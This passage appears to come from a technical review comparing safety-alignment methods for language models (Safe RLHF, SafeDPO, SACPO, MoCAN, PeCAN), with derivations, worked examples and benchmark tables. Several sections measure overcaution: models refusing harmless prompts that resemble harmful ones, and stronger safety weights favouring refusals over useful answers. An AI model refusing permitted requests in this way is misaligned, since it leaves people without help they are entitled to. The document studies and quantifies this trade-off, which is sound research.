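Well-chosen examples can do much more, as *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues) showed in September 2023, a month before the Safe RLHF preprint. The researchers added a few hundred safety demonstrations, about 3% of the training examples, to Alpaca-style instruction data. The resulting models were substantially safer and lost little on standard tests of ability. Adding too many demonstrations made the models start refusing harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

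A few hundred good demonstrations thus improved safety more than tens of thousands of mixed-quality entries, which barely improved it. An Alpaca model trained with a small set of safety demonstrations would be an informative baseline for Safe RLHF and would take little compute to train. If it came close to Beaver on safety, the case for the constrained method would depend on helpfulness and over-refusal.

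### Extra data

Alpaca had none of the preference labels or red-team prompts used to train Beaver v3, so comparing the two cannot show how much of the gain came from the constraint and how much from the data.

The test set makes this worse because some of its prompts come from the same red-teaming phases as Beaver v3's training data. Part of Beaver v3's advantage may therefore come from training on similar attacks, and its lead could be smaller on attacks that were new to both models.

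Even so, one round of training seems to be enough for most of the safety gain. Kim and colleagues trained Safe RLHF once, on the fixed PKU-SafeRLHF-30K dataset, and the share of safe responses rose from 45.49% to 88.97%. Beaver v3's 97.55% is higher, but it comes from different test prompts and human judges, so the difference does not measure how much two more rounds added.

The later data may matter more for helpfulness, since the third round was the one that mainly raised the reward. Dai and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their comparison with ordinary PPO, which they trained only on answers from the first round. That comparison is therefore more useful than the one between Beaver v3 and Alpaca.

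### Which Alpaca?

The name "Alpaca-7B" covers more than one model. Dai and colleagues built theirs on the original LLaMA-7B. Their group, PKU-Alignment, created its Hugging Face page on July 17, 2023, and the page's tags link to the LLaMA and Safe RLHF papers. The group added a separate version, *alpaca-7b-reproduced-llama-2*, on May 8, apparently in 2024. That version has a tag for the Llama 2 paper instead.

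The table lists the starting model for each of the main comparisons. SafeDPO is a version of DPO that uses safety labels to reorder or discard preference pairs. MoCAN and PeCAN are other constrained methods that Kim and colleagues retrained for comparison.

| Models under test | Starting model | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver v1 (Dai and colleagues) | Alpaca-7B (reproduced) | LLaMA-7B |
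| RePO, main test | Alpaca-7B | Probably LLaMA-7B, since the team cites Stanford and Safe RLHF for it |
| RePO, second test | Llama 3.2 3B after SFT on Alpaca's examples | Llama 3.2 3B |
| SafeDPO, DPO and Safe RLHF (Kim and colleagues) | Llama 2 version of Alpaca, then SFT on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | Llama 2 7B |
| MoCAN and PeCAN (Kim and colleagues) | Alpaca-7B without the extra SFT | Uncertain |
| SACPO (published model, tested by Kim and colleagues) | Alpaca-7B | Uncertain, probably LLaMA-7B |

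The entry for SACPO rests on dates. Its preprint appeared in April 2024, shortly before PKU-Alignment seems to have added the Llama 2 version.

The Safe RLHF and SafeDPO studies also use the label "SFT" for different models. In the Safe RLHF study, it refers to Alpaca itself, while in the SafeDPO study it refers to Alpaca after further training on the safety dataset. Gains "over SFT" in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

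It is hard to say how much the difference between LLaMA and Llama 2 matters here. The gap between Llama and Mistral in Sharma and colleagues' study shows that the pretrained model can greatly affect helpfulness, but it may have little effect on initial safety, judging by the RePO team's two starting models.

Kim and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their main comparison because they trained SafeDPO, the DPO baselines and Safe RLHF from the same model. A better pretrained model therefore can't explain the differences among them. Their comparisons with SACPO, MoCAN and PeCAN are less reliable. The risk is greatest when someone compares scores from different papers, because the newer method may score higher because it started from a newer pretrained model.

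### The case for a weak start

Dai and colleagues had good reasons to begin with Alpaca. One is that large changes are easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% harmful responses to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 55 test prompts per model. For a fall from 2% to 1%, they need about 2,300. Human judgments are expensive, so researchers who start with a very safe model could miss a real improvement.

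The other reason is computing time. Kim and colleagues needed about nine hours on a 16-GPU machine for the reinforcement learning stage of a single Safe RLHF run on a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, trying 24 combinations of settings would take about nine days. A baseline needs this kind of thorough search for a fair comparison, and larger models would make the search even harder.

Keeping costs down is a reason to start from a small model, but not necessarily a poorly trained one. A 7-billion-parameter model with better SFT data costs about as much to train further as Alpaca does. Safety gains are easier to see when the starting model gives many harmful answers, but this is equally true for every method that starts from that model. Researchers can therefore keep Alpaca as the starting point and still compare a new method against a well-tuned baseline also trained from Alpaca.

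## Does constrained training differ in principle from ordinary training with the right weights?

Constrained training does not differ in principle from ordinary training with the right weights. The best model under a limit on average harm is also the best model for ordinary RLHF on a single score, the reward minus a fixed multiple of the harm. A constrained method may be better at finding that multiple or training with it, but ordinary training could also reach its ideal result.

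### Two problems with one solution

Take the Safe RLHF problem with a safety margin of zero, and include the KL penalty in the objective. Let a policy $\pi$ be any assignment of probabilities to answers. The problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le 0.$$

Now hold $\lambda$ fixed and subtract $\lambda\, C(\pi)$ from the objective. The result is

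$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

which is the objective of ordinary RLHF with the score $r - \lambda c$ in place of $r$. The result behind DPO gives its solution:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{u(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z_\lambda(x)}, \qquad u = r - \lambda c,$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, include a short proof. For each prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z_\lambda(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_\lambda$. The first part is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi_\lambda$ are identical.

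To connect this with the limit, suppose that at some weight $\lambda^*$ the average cost of $\pi_{\lambda^*}$ is exactly zero. Let $\pi$ be any other policy that respects the limit. Then

$$R(\pi) \;\le\; R(\pi) - \lambda^* C(\pi) \;\le\; R(\pi_{\lambda^*}) - \lambda^* C(\pi_{\lambda^*}) \;=\; R(\pi_{\lambda^*}).$$

The first inequality holds because $C(\pi)$ is not positive, and the second because $\pi_{\lambda^*}$ maximizes the weighted objective. The final equality holds because the average cost of $\pi_{\lambda^*}$ is zero. So no policy within the limit can do better than $\pi_{\lambda^*}$, which ordinary training on $r - \lambda^* c$ would also produce. If the helpfulness-only policy is already within the limit, $\lambda^*$ is 0.

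### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and $\beta = 1$. Answer A is harmful, with a starting probability of 0.5, a reward of 2 and a cost of 2. Answer B is safe and useful, with a starting probability of 0.2, a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Answer C is a refusal, with a starting probability of 0.3, a reward of −1 and a cost of −2. The table shows the formula's results at several weights, and its last row shows the best policy when every harmful answer is banned.

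| Policy | A: harmful | B: safe and useful | C: refusal | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 0.20 |
| λ = 0 (helpfulness only) | 85.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 1.52 |
| λ = 0.674 (limit just met) | 39.1% | 43.5% | 17.3% | 0.00 |
| λ = 1.3 | 7.3% | 53.1% | 39.6% | −1.18 |
| λ = 2 | 0.7% | 39.7% | 59.6% | −1.58 |
| Ban on harmful answers | 0% | 83.1% | 16.9% | −1.17 |

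The average cost reaches zero near $\lambda = 0.67$, and the resulting policy still gives the harmful answer about 39% of the time. This policy is the correct solution to the problem as stated, because the negative costs of B and C offset the positive cost of A.

Raising the weight makes A less likely, but it also favors the refusal (C) over the useful answer (B), because C has a lower cost. At $\lambda = 1.3$ the average cost is about the same as under the ban, but the policy refuses 40% of the time instead of 17% and is still harmful 7% of the time. The ban penalizes neither B nor C, so how often the policy chooses one over the other depends only on their rewards and starting probabilities.

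### When the equivalence holds

The proof requires a weight at which the average cost is zero. The average cost of $\pi_\lambda$ falls as $\lambda$ rises, so it will cross zero if some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit of zero. This is Slater's condition. Wachi and colleagues point out that it is easy to meet here, because a model that refuses anything risky would satisfy it.

Such a policy also puts an upper bound on the weight. Wachi and colleagues show that $\lambda^*$ is at most the loss in $R$ from switching to the cautious policy, divided by the amount by which that policy beats the limit. In the example, a model that always refuses beats the limit by 2, which gives a bound of 1.55, so a search for the weight could ignore larger values.

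A more demanding condition is that the model can represent every policy. Over all possible policies, the objective is concave and the limit is linear, so every local optimum is also a global one. A neural network can represent only some policies, and the problem is not concave in the network's parameters. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the constrained and weighted problems have the same optimal value for a general class of policies, and approximately the same value for sufficiently rich parameterized ones. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), about training language models to write database queries, reaches a similar result, in which the gap between the two optimal values depends mainly on how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy and vanishes if the approximation is perfect. Large language models are flexible, so the gap may be small, but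 neither result guarantees that training will find the optimum.

Both sides of a comparison must also use the same objective. The ICLR version of Safe RLHF divides the combined score by $1 + \lambda$ but does not divide the KL penalty. A fixed-weight run that uses the same final $\lambda$ without dividing the score therefore needs a KL coefficient of $\beta(1+\lambda)$. With $\beta$ instead, the runs would also differ in the relative strength of their KL penalties, so a difference in their results would be little evidence of the constraint's effect.

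### Methods that put the weight into DPO

Several later methods use the equivalence directly. They solve the constrained problem with one or more ordinary DPO runs.

SACPO, the method of Wachi and colleagues, relies on the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. If $\pi_r$ is the best policy for helpfulness alone, then

$$\pi_{\lambda^*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_r(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda^*}{\beta}\, c(x,y)\right).$$

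Training can therefore deal with one goal at a time:

1. Run DPO on the helpfulness rankings, with the SFT model as the reference and $\beta$ as the coefficient.
2. Run DPO on the harmlessness rankings, with the model from step 1 as the reference and $\beta/\lambda$ as the coefficient.

In the example, step 1 gives the helpfulness-only row of the table. With $\lambda = 0.674$, step 2 multiplies the probability of A by 0.26, of B by 1.96 and of C by 3.85. Normalizing the products gives the row where the limit is just met.

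In theory the order of the steps makes no difference, and Wachi and colleagues usually got comparable models with either order. Some settings gave noticeably different results, however, especially when safety came first and $\beta/\lambda$ was 0.01. They suspect that the network could not represent the ideal policy or that DPO did not fully optimize it.

Wachi and colleagues trained SACPO models with a range of values for $\beta/\lambda$ and compared them instead of calculating $\lambda^*$. They also proposed P-SACPO, which trains one deliberately overcautious model and averages its parameters with those of the helpfulness-only model in various proportions. Trying a new proportion requires no further training, but the equivalence does not cover P-SACPO, because averaging two networks' parameters is not the same as choosing an intermediate $\lambda$.

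Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, compute the weight before any constrained training starts. They use the function

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right],$$

written here for a limit of zero. Its slope at any $\lambda$ is minus the average cost of $\pi_\lambda$, so its lowest point is at $\lambda^*$. In the example, $D$ is 1.47 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.90 at 0.674 and 1.03 at 1. The formula needs only answers from the starting model and their scores, so a computer can find the minimum without training a language model at all.

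In MoCAN, the version for developers who already have reward and cost models, the procedure is:

1. Sample answers from the starting model and score them for reward and cost.
2. Find the $\lambda$ that minimizes $D$.
3. Relabel a set of answer pairs using the score $r - \lambda c$, drawing each winner at random with its Bradley–Terry probability.
4. Run DPO once on the relabeled pairs.

With the example's $\lambda^*$, the combined scores are 0.65 for A, 1.67 for B and 0.35 for C. B would beat A in about 74% of the relabeled training comparisons, but the average limit is lenient enough that A, the harmful answer, would still beat C, the refusal, in about 58%.

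Huang and colleagues estimated the weight $\lambda$ from 128 Alpaca answers to each of 1,000 prompts. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable estimate when the limit was reasonably strict. The number of answers per prompt mattered more. With fewer than about 100 answers, the estimate tended to be too large, which would make the model more cautious than the limit requires.

PeCAN works without separate reward and cost models. It first uses DPO to train one model only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness, then scores each answer by how much that training changed the answer's log-probability. In theory it should match MoCAN, but it did slightly worse in Huang and colleagues' tests, and they attribute most of the difference to inaccurate scores from those two models.

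PeCAN learns from rankings alone, so it cannot use an absolute limit on harm. Huang and colleagues instead require the trained model to be safer than its starting model by a chosen margin. For a given starting model, the two kinds of limit are mathematically interchangeable, but the same margin permits more harm when training begins from a less safe model such as Alpaca.

Other methods adjust the weight $\lambda$ between DPO runs. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces C-DPO, which relabels pairs using the current $\lambda$, runs DPO and then updates $\lambda$. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) object that SACPO needs to know the best $\lambda$ in advance. Their method first trains a helpfulness-only model with DPO, then runs DPO repeatedly on the harmlessness rankings while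 adjusting $\lambda$. It trains two kinds of model, while Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and the language model.

### A limit on every answer

Banning every harmful answer is a different problem from limiting the average cost of answers, and has a different solution. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* demonstrates this by training a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer, but the paper's method, RePO, reduced the number of unsafe answers.

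RePO replaces the cost with $\max(c, 0)$, so safe answers all have a cost of zero and cannot offset harmful ones. This is still a weighted score. A large enough weight makes harmful answers as unlikely as desired, but no finite weight rules them out, because the exponential formula never gives an answer a probability of zero. In the example, subtracting a flat penalty of about 6.3 from the harmful answer's reward lowers its probability to 1%.

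In SafeDPO, Kim and colleagues make this penalty infinite by setting the reward of each harmful answer to minus infinity and leaving the rewards of safe answers unchanged. The usual formula then gives every harmful answer zero probability, and safe answers keep their relative odds from helpfulness-only training. This requires the starting model to give safe answers at least some minimum probability on every prompt, and a refusal can count as a safe answer.

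No cost model is necessary, because an infinite penalty settles every comparison between a safe answer and a harmful one. Kim and colleagues apply three rules to the helpfulness pairs and then run DPO:

- If the winner is safe, keep the pair.
- If the winner is harmful and the loser is safe, swap them.
- If both answers are harmful, drop the pair.

The third rule can discard a lot of data when the starting model is weak. It would have dropped 44% of the pairs in the first round of Safe RLHF. If every pair for a prompt contains two harmful answers, SafeDPO learns nothing directly about how to answer that prompt and depends on what it learns from other prompts.

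An optional margin, $\Delta$, pushes safe and harmful answers further apart. For a pair with one of each, the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \Delta\right).$$

Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the ideal policy unchanged. That policy already gives harmful answers zero probability, so the gap between the two log terms is infinite and exceeds any finite margin.

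A real run never gets that far, and the margin has a large effect on it. Kim and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 10$ in their main comparison. At the start of training, the margin raises the strength of the update on a mixed pair from half its maximum to nearly its maximum. It falls back to half only after the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one have grown by a factor of $e^{100}$. A margin of 50 made the model less helpful, which Kim and colleagues link to known problems with pushing down the probability of unwanted text too aggressively.

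The ideal ban in the example does not favor refusals, but a trained model may not separate harmful requests from harmless ones as cleanly. SafeDPO refused 12.4% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF in the same test. Kim and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the strict limit. Incorrect safety labels could add to the problem, since one wrong label can reverse a pair.

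Researchers have also tried limits stricter than an average but looser than a ban. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even its average limit, and adds one that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of only its mean.

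### The natural rival

Given this equivalence, a constrained method should have to beat a DPO or PPO run that also uses the safety data, either with a tuned weight on the cost or with pairs relabeled to favor safe answers.

DPO on a single ranking trains for only one of the two goals. Training on helpfulness alone corresponds to $\lambda = 0$. Training on harmlessness alone gives the reward no weight, and with a coefficient of 1 the example's policy then refuses 78% of the time. Any sensible weight between these extremes would produce a model that is safer than the helpfulness-only one and more helpful than the harmlessness-only one. Beating both in this way therefore shows that combining the goals works, but not that doing so requires a constraint.

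SafeDPO is probably the easiest strong baseline to run against Safe RLHF, since it needs about as much compute as plain DPO and uses labels already in the dataset. But it enforces a stricter limit, so a comparison should measure both helpfulness and over-refusal. PPO with the weight fixed at a well-chosen value is the closest match for testing the effect of adjusting the multiplier during training, because the reinforcement learning stays the same.

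### What an adaptive weight adds

Wachi and colleagues warn against solving the constrained problem by fixing $\lambda$, a mistake known as the "scalarization fallacy". Huang and colleagues also note that an arbitrary fixed weight may not give the right solution. The equivalence requires the weight to be $\lambda^*$, so neither warning contradicts it.

Without the KL penalty, the best policy within the limit in this example would give A one third of the time and B two thirds. No fixed weight makes that mixture the only best policy. Below $\lambda = 1/3$, the trained policy would always give A, and just above it always B. At exactly 1/3 the two answers tie, so any mixture of them scores equally well. The KL penalty removes the tie and gives each weight a single best policy.

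A small penalty still leaves the result very sensitive to the weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the policy in the example meets its limit at $\lambda \approx 0.39$. It is harmful 87% of the time at $\lambda = 0.3$ but only 2% at $\lambda = 0.5$. Averaging over thousands of prompts would make this change more gradual, but a coarse search could still miss the right weight by a wide margin.

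An adaptive multiplier can avoid much of that search. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should use constraints whenever a requirement is not negotiable. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable fixed weight took seven training runs, while a constrained method can meet the requirement in one. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried landed on the target, but an adaptive multiplier did so at 15 of 20 learning rates. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight.

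They also give a simple problem that no fixed weight can solve: minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. Any fixed weight sends $x$ to one end of the range, but the right answer lies between the ends. The ideal language-model problem is concave and does not have this difficulty, but a real network might. Adapting the weight does not always work either, since the plain multiplier update needs damping to converge on the cosine problem.

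Instability is a concern for language models too. Wachi and colleagues avoided updating $\lambda$ during training because measurements of a model's safety are noisy and repeated optimization is slow. Huang and colleagues point out that the standard alternating updates are not guaranteed to converge, even in the ideal problem. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the update and proves convergence for the final model, not just for an average over the run.

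Ramirez and colleagues' other main argument is about accountability. Outsiders can check a stated limit, whereas a developer can relax a fixed weight and call it tuning. Their example is a language model that must produce no unsafe answers but ends up producing a few in exchange for some helpfulness. An average-cost limit permits the same exchange, as the 39% in the worked example shows. Safe RLHF also sets its limit in the units of a learned score, and few outsiders could say whether an average of −3 is safe enough. A maximum share of harmful answers would be easier to check.

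The saving in computation is the more convincing advantage over a fixed-weight PPO baseline, because each new weight requires another full reinforcement learning run. It is a weaker argument against MoCAN, which can test a new limit using answers it has already scored and trains the language model only after finding the weight.

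## Does Safe RLHF beat DPO trained on the same preference data?

Safe RLHF beats some DPO models trained on the same data, but generally not those that make good use of the safety judgments. SACPO, MoCAN and SafeDPO all build safety information into DPO training, and the paper introducing each method reports that it balances helpfulness and harmlessness better than Safe RLHF. The results for DPO trained on a single ranking are mixed.

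### Two DPO runs in sequence

Wachi and colleagues started from the reproduced Alpaca-7B and trained on about 30,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. Beaver v1, the model from the first round of Safe RLHF, was trained under essentially the same conditions. Beaver v2 and v3 had more and better data, so v1 is the fair comparison. The team tested the published Beaver v1 instead of training its own copy, so a poor reimplementation can't explain the result.

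GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca's for helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval and for harmlessness on 83 red-team prompts from the Safe RLHF study. In the table, 50% means no improvement over Alpaca. SACPO runs DPO first on the helpfulness rankings and then on the harmlessness rankings, and a smaller $\beta/\lambda$ gives safety more weight in the second run.

| Model | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
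|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (Beaver v1) | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| DPO, helpfulness rankings only | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| DPO, harmlessness rankings only | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.05 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.025 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| P-SACPO, 75% cautious model | 76.4% | 76.8% |

Three of the four SACPO models scored higher than Safe RLHF on both measures, although the lead on harmlessness at 0.05 was only half a point. P-SACPO, which averages the parameters of a helpfulness-only model and an overcautious one, also scored higher on both.

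DPO trained only on the harmlessness rankings, with no helpfulness labels, was about as helpful as Safe RLHF and won 12 points more often on harmlessness. So Safe RLHF did not clearly beat it in this test.

Safe RLHF scored about 20 points lower on helpfulness than the helpfulness-only model, and P-SACPO only 3 points lower. Some of the 20-point gap may come from using PPO instead of DPO rather than from the safety constraint.

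The test was small. With 83 prompts and a win rate of 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 83}$, or 5.5 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way. For the 129 helpfulness prompts, it is about 9 points. Wachi and colleagues report much smaller spreads, mostly below 1.5 points, but they got these by having GPT-4 score the same answers three times. This measures how consistently GPT-4 scores, but not how much the results would vary with different prompts.

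SACPO's best-balanced setting, 0.025, led Safe RLHF by 9 points on helpfulness and 11 on harmlessness. If the two models' results were independent, the margins of error would be about 12 and 13 points, so neither lead would be conclusive. The true margins are probably narrower because both models answered the same prompts. P-SACPO's 17-point lead on helpfulness is convincing, but its 8-point lead on harmlessness is not.

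The pattern across settings is more persuasive than any one of these gaps. Wachi and colleagues also ran the two steps in the opposite order, and six of the eight two-step DPO models beat Safe RLHF on both measures. They also averaged the parameters of the two single-ranking DPO models, and one such mixture matched Safe RLHF on harmlessness, at 69.0%, and beat it by 10 points on helpfulness. These results all depend on the same prompts and Beaver answers, so they are not independent confirmations, but they make it unlikely that one lucky setting explains SACPO's success.

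Some two-step combinations failed. When the team replaced the second DPO run with KTO, a method that learns from individual answers labeled good or bad, harmlessness win rates fell to between 45% and 53%. The researchers suspect that KTO is unsuitable for the safety step but have not determined why.

SACPO had an advantage in this comparison because it was tested at several trade-offs between helpfulness and safety, while Safe RLHF was tested at only one, with an average-cost limit of zero. A stricter limit would probably have made Safe RLHF safer and less helpful, but nobody tested whether a range of limits would have produced a model that matched SACPO.

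### The same scores without PPO

The MoCAN comparison is a closer test of the adaptive multiplier. Huang and colleagues used the published reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF, calculated a fixed weight on safety, relabeled the preference pairs and ran DPO once. Their model and Beaver v1 therefore had the same kind of starting model and very similar information about helpfulness and harm, and differed mainly in how training used that information.

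GPT-4 Turbo judged the models' responses against Alpaca's, using the Safe RLHF prompts for safety and the same AlpacaEval category as the SACPO study for helpfulness. Huang and colleagues plotted the win rates for several weights alongside those of Beaver v1 and single-ranking DPO, and report that MoCAN was the safest method at any given level of helpfulness. They give the win rates only in the plot, so the size of MoCAN's lead is hard to judge.

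In a separate test, the team checked whether the calculated weight had the effect the theory predicts. For eight weights between 0.1 and 2, they predicted how much the average safety score would improve, then trained a model with each weight and measured the improvement. Six predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval of the measured result. At a weight of 0.75, for example, the prediction was 2.82 and the interval ran from 2.49 to 3.07. In the other two cases, the model became slightly safer than predicted.

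This is good evidence that a developer can choose the weight before training instead of adjusting it during reinforcement learning. However, the improvement was measured with the same cost model that Huang and colleagues used to relabel the training pairs. The test therefore shows that a developer can control that model's score, but this may differ from controlling actual harm.

The single-ranking DPO baselines in this study may have been weak. The team tried two values of $\beta$ for harmlessness and one for helpfulness, all at a single learning rate. In a published sample, the harmlessness-only model with $\beta = 0.01$ refuses to help with a phishing email, but its reply begins "I how to to suggest". A sample from PeCAN, the version without separate reward and cost models, is also garbled. Such errors can appear when training moves a model too far from its reference model, and a better-tuned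 DPO baseline might have avoided them.

The wording of the safety test is another weakness. The printed prompt introduces GPT-4 Turbo as a judge of safety, but then asks it to evaluate "helpfulness and quality" before listing the categories of harm. If the researchers used that wording, an answer could win on safety partly because it was better written.

### A larger test from one starting model

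Kim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and three DPO baselines from the same starting model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, and tested them on 798 prompts. They also tested the published SACPO and P-SACPO models, which were trained from a different one.

Two of the baselines used one ranking each. The third, DPO-SafeBetter, used the helpfulness ranking but dropped every pair whose preferred answer was harmful. SafeDPO keeps more of the data by swapping the two answers when the preferred one is harmful and the other is safe.

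Peking University's unified reward and cost models scored the answers. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so Kim and colleagues fixed the scale at 0 for the SFT starting model and 10 for helpfulness-only DPO. Safe RLHF scored 4.23, or about 42% of helpfulness-only DPO's reward gain over the SFT model. An answer counts as harmless if its cost is zero or less.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio |
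|---|---|---|
| SFT starting model | 0 | 45.49% |
| DPO, helpfulness rankings | 10 | 37.59% |
| DPO, harmlessness rankings | 0.52 | 75.69% |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 9.08 | 49.75% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 88.97% |
| SACPO | 2.80 | 89.60% |
| P-SACPO | 3.88 | 85.46% |
| SafeDPO | 4.61 | 96.87% |

Here Safe RLHF beat DPO trained only on the harmlessness ranking by 13 points on the harmless ratio and almost 4 on helpfulness. DPO trained only on the helpfulness ranking was much more helpful than Safe RLHF but gave harmful answers most of the time.

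SafeDPO was the exception to Safe RLHF's success, with a harmless ratio 8 points higher. That lead is too large to be due to the choice of prompts. On 81 prompts, exactly one of the two models gave a safe answer, and it was SafeDPO on 72 of them. If the models were equally safe, each should have given the safe answer on about half.

In this table, SafeDPO is safer and about as helpful, with only a small lead in helpfulness. One point on the scale equals 0.575 units of the reward model's original score, so SafeDPO's lead of 0.38 points is about 0.22 units. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer an answer with that much more reward about 55% of the time.

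SafeDPO used only the helpfulness rankings and the safety labels, while Safe RLHF also used the harmlessness rankings. Safety labels alone were not enough. DPO-SafeBetter used them to drop pairs in which a harmful answer was preferred, but this raised the harmless ratio only to about 50%. SafeDPO's swapped pairs teach the model to prefer the safe answer when a harmful one seemed more helpful.

SACPO matched Safe RLHF's harmless ratio but scored lower on helpfulness, which only partly agrees with its developers' results. Wachi and colleagues, who developed SACPO, found it more helpful than Beaver v1, a version of Safe RLHF. They measured helpfulness on ordinary prompts, while most of the prompts here invite harmful answers, so SACPO's lead may hold for everyday questions without extending to sensitive ones. The two studies also used different versions of Safe RLHF, and the published SACPO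 model did not have the extra supervised training that the other models received.

### Why harmlessness-only DPO did so differently

Harmlessness-only DPO outperformed Safe RLHF in one study and did much worse in the other. Different training settings are a likely reason. Wachi and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Kim and colleagues used a lower learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a higher $\beta$ of $0.1$, which keeps the model closer to the reference model. Both teams made three passes through the data.

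The studies also differed in their judges, prompts and starting models, so the settings may not be the whole explanation. But an experiment in the SafeDPO study suggests that the study's harmlessness-only baseline had not learned as much as it could.

Kim and colleagues gave their DPO baselines SafeDPO's optional margin, which pushes safe and harmful answers further apart. Each entry below lists helpfulness, then the harmless ratio.

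| Margin | DPO, harmlessness rankings | DPO, helpfulness rankings | DPO-SafeBetter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 / 76.82% | 10.00 / 38.60% | 9.04 / 50.50% |
| 2 | 1.62 / 86.25% | 9.98 / 43.75% | 8.84 / 56.00% |
| 5 | 3.11 / 90.13% | 9.60 / 49.50% | 8.90 / 60.50% |
| 10 | 3.43 / 93.88% | 9.18 / 51.63% | 8.82 / 62.13% |

The scores without a margin differ slightly from those in the main table, so differences of about a point in the harmless ratio are not meaningful. But adding a margin of 10 to harmlessness-only DPO raised its harmless ratio by 17 points, to 5 points above Safe RLHF's, and brought its helpfulness score within a point of Safe RLHF's. This model used harmlessness rankings and safety labels but no helpfulness rankings.

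Changing one setting brought harmlessness-only DPO from clearly behind Safe RLHF to nearly level with it, safer but slightly less helpful. Kim and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that the margin alone cannot match SafeDPO, and their results support this. For judging Safe RLHF, it matters more that its lead over harmlessness-only DPO depended on how the team had set up DPO.

The margin did much less for the two baselines trained on helpfulness rankings. In the full set of these rankings, some pairs favor a harmful answer over a safe one, and the margin only weakens their effect. SafeDPO reverses those pairs. Kim and colleagues report that even with no margin, SafeDPO was about as helpful and harmless as Safe RLHF. Without the margin, SafeDPO is ordinary DPO on reordered data, so this result is strong evidence that a baseline trained on the same data can match Safe RLHF.

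### MoCAN and PeCAN in the retest

Kim and colleagues also trained MoCAN and PeCAN with the public code and got much worse results than the methods' developers had reported.

| Method and weight on safety | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio |
|---|---|---|
| MoCAN, λ = 0.1 | 5.97 | 40.50% |
| MoCAN, λ = 0.5 | 6.51 | 40.13% |
| MoCAN, λ = 0.9 | 6.02 | 45.13% |
| MoCAN, λ = 2.0 | 5.97 | 49.75% |
| PeCAN, λ = 0.15 | 5.35 | 48.38% |
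| PeCAN, λ = 1.0 | 0.85 | 87.88% |
| PeCAN, λ = 3.2 | 0.61 | 90.63% |

MoCAN was more helpful than Safe RLHF but gave harmful answers at least half the time. Making the weight 20 times larger raised its harmless ratio by only 9 points. At the two larger weights, PeCAN became about as safe as Safe RLHF but lost most of its helpfulness. No test covered weights between 0.15 and 1.0, where PeCAN might have balanced safety and helpfulness better.

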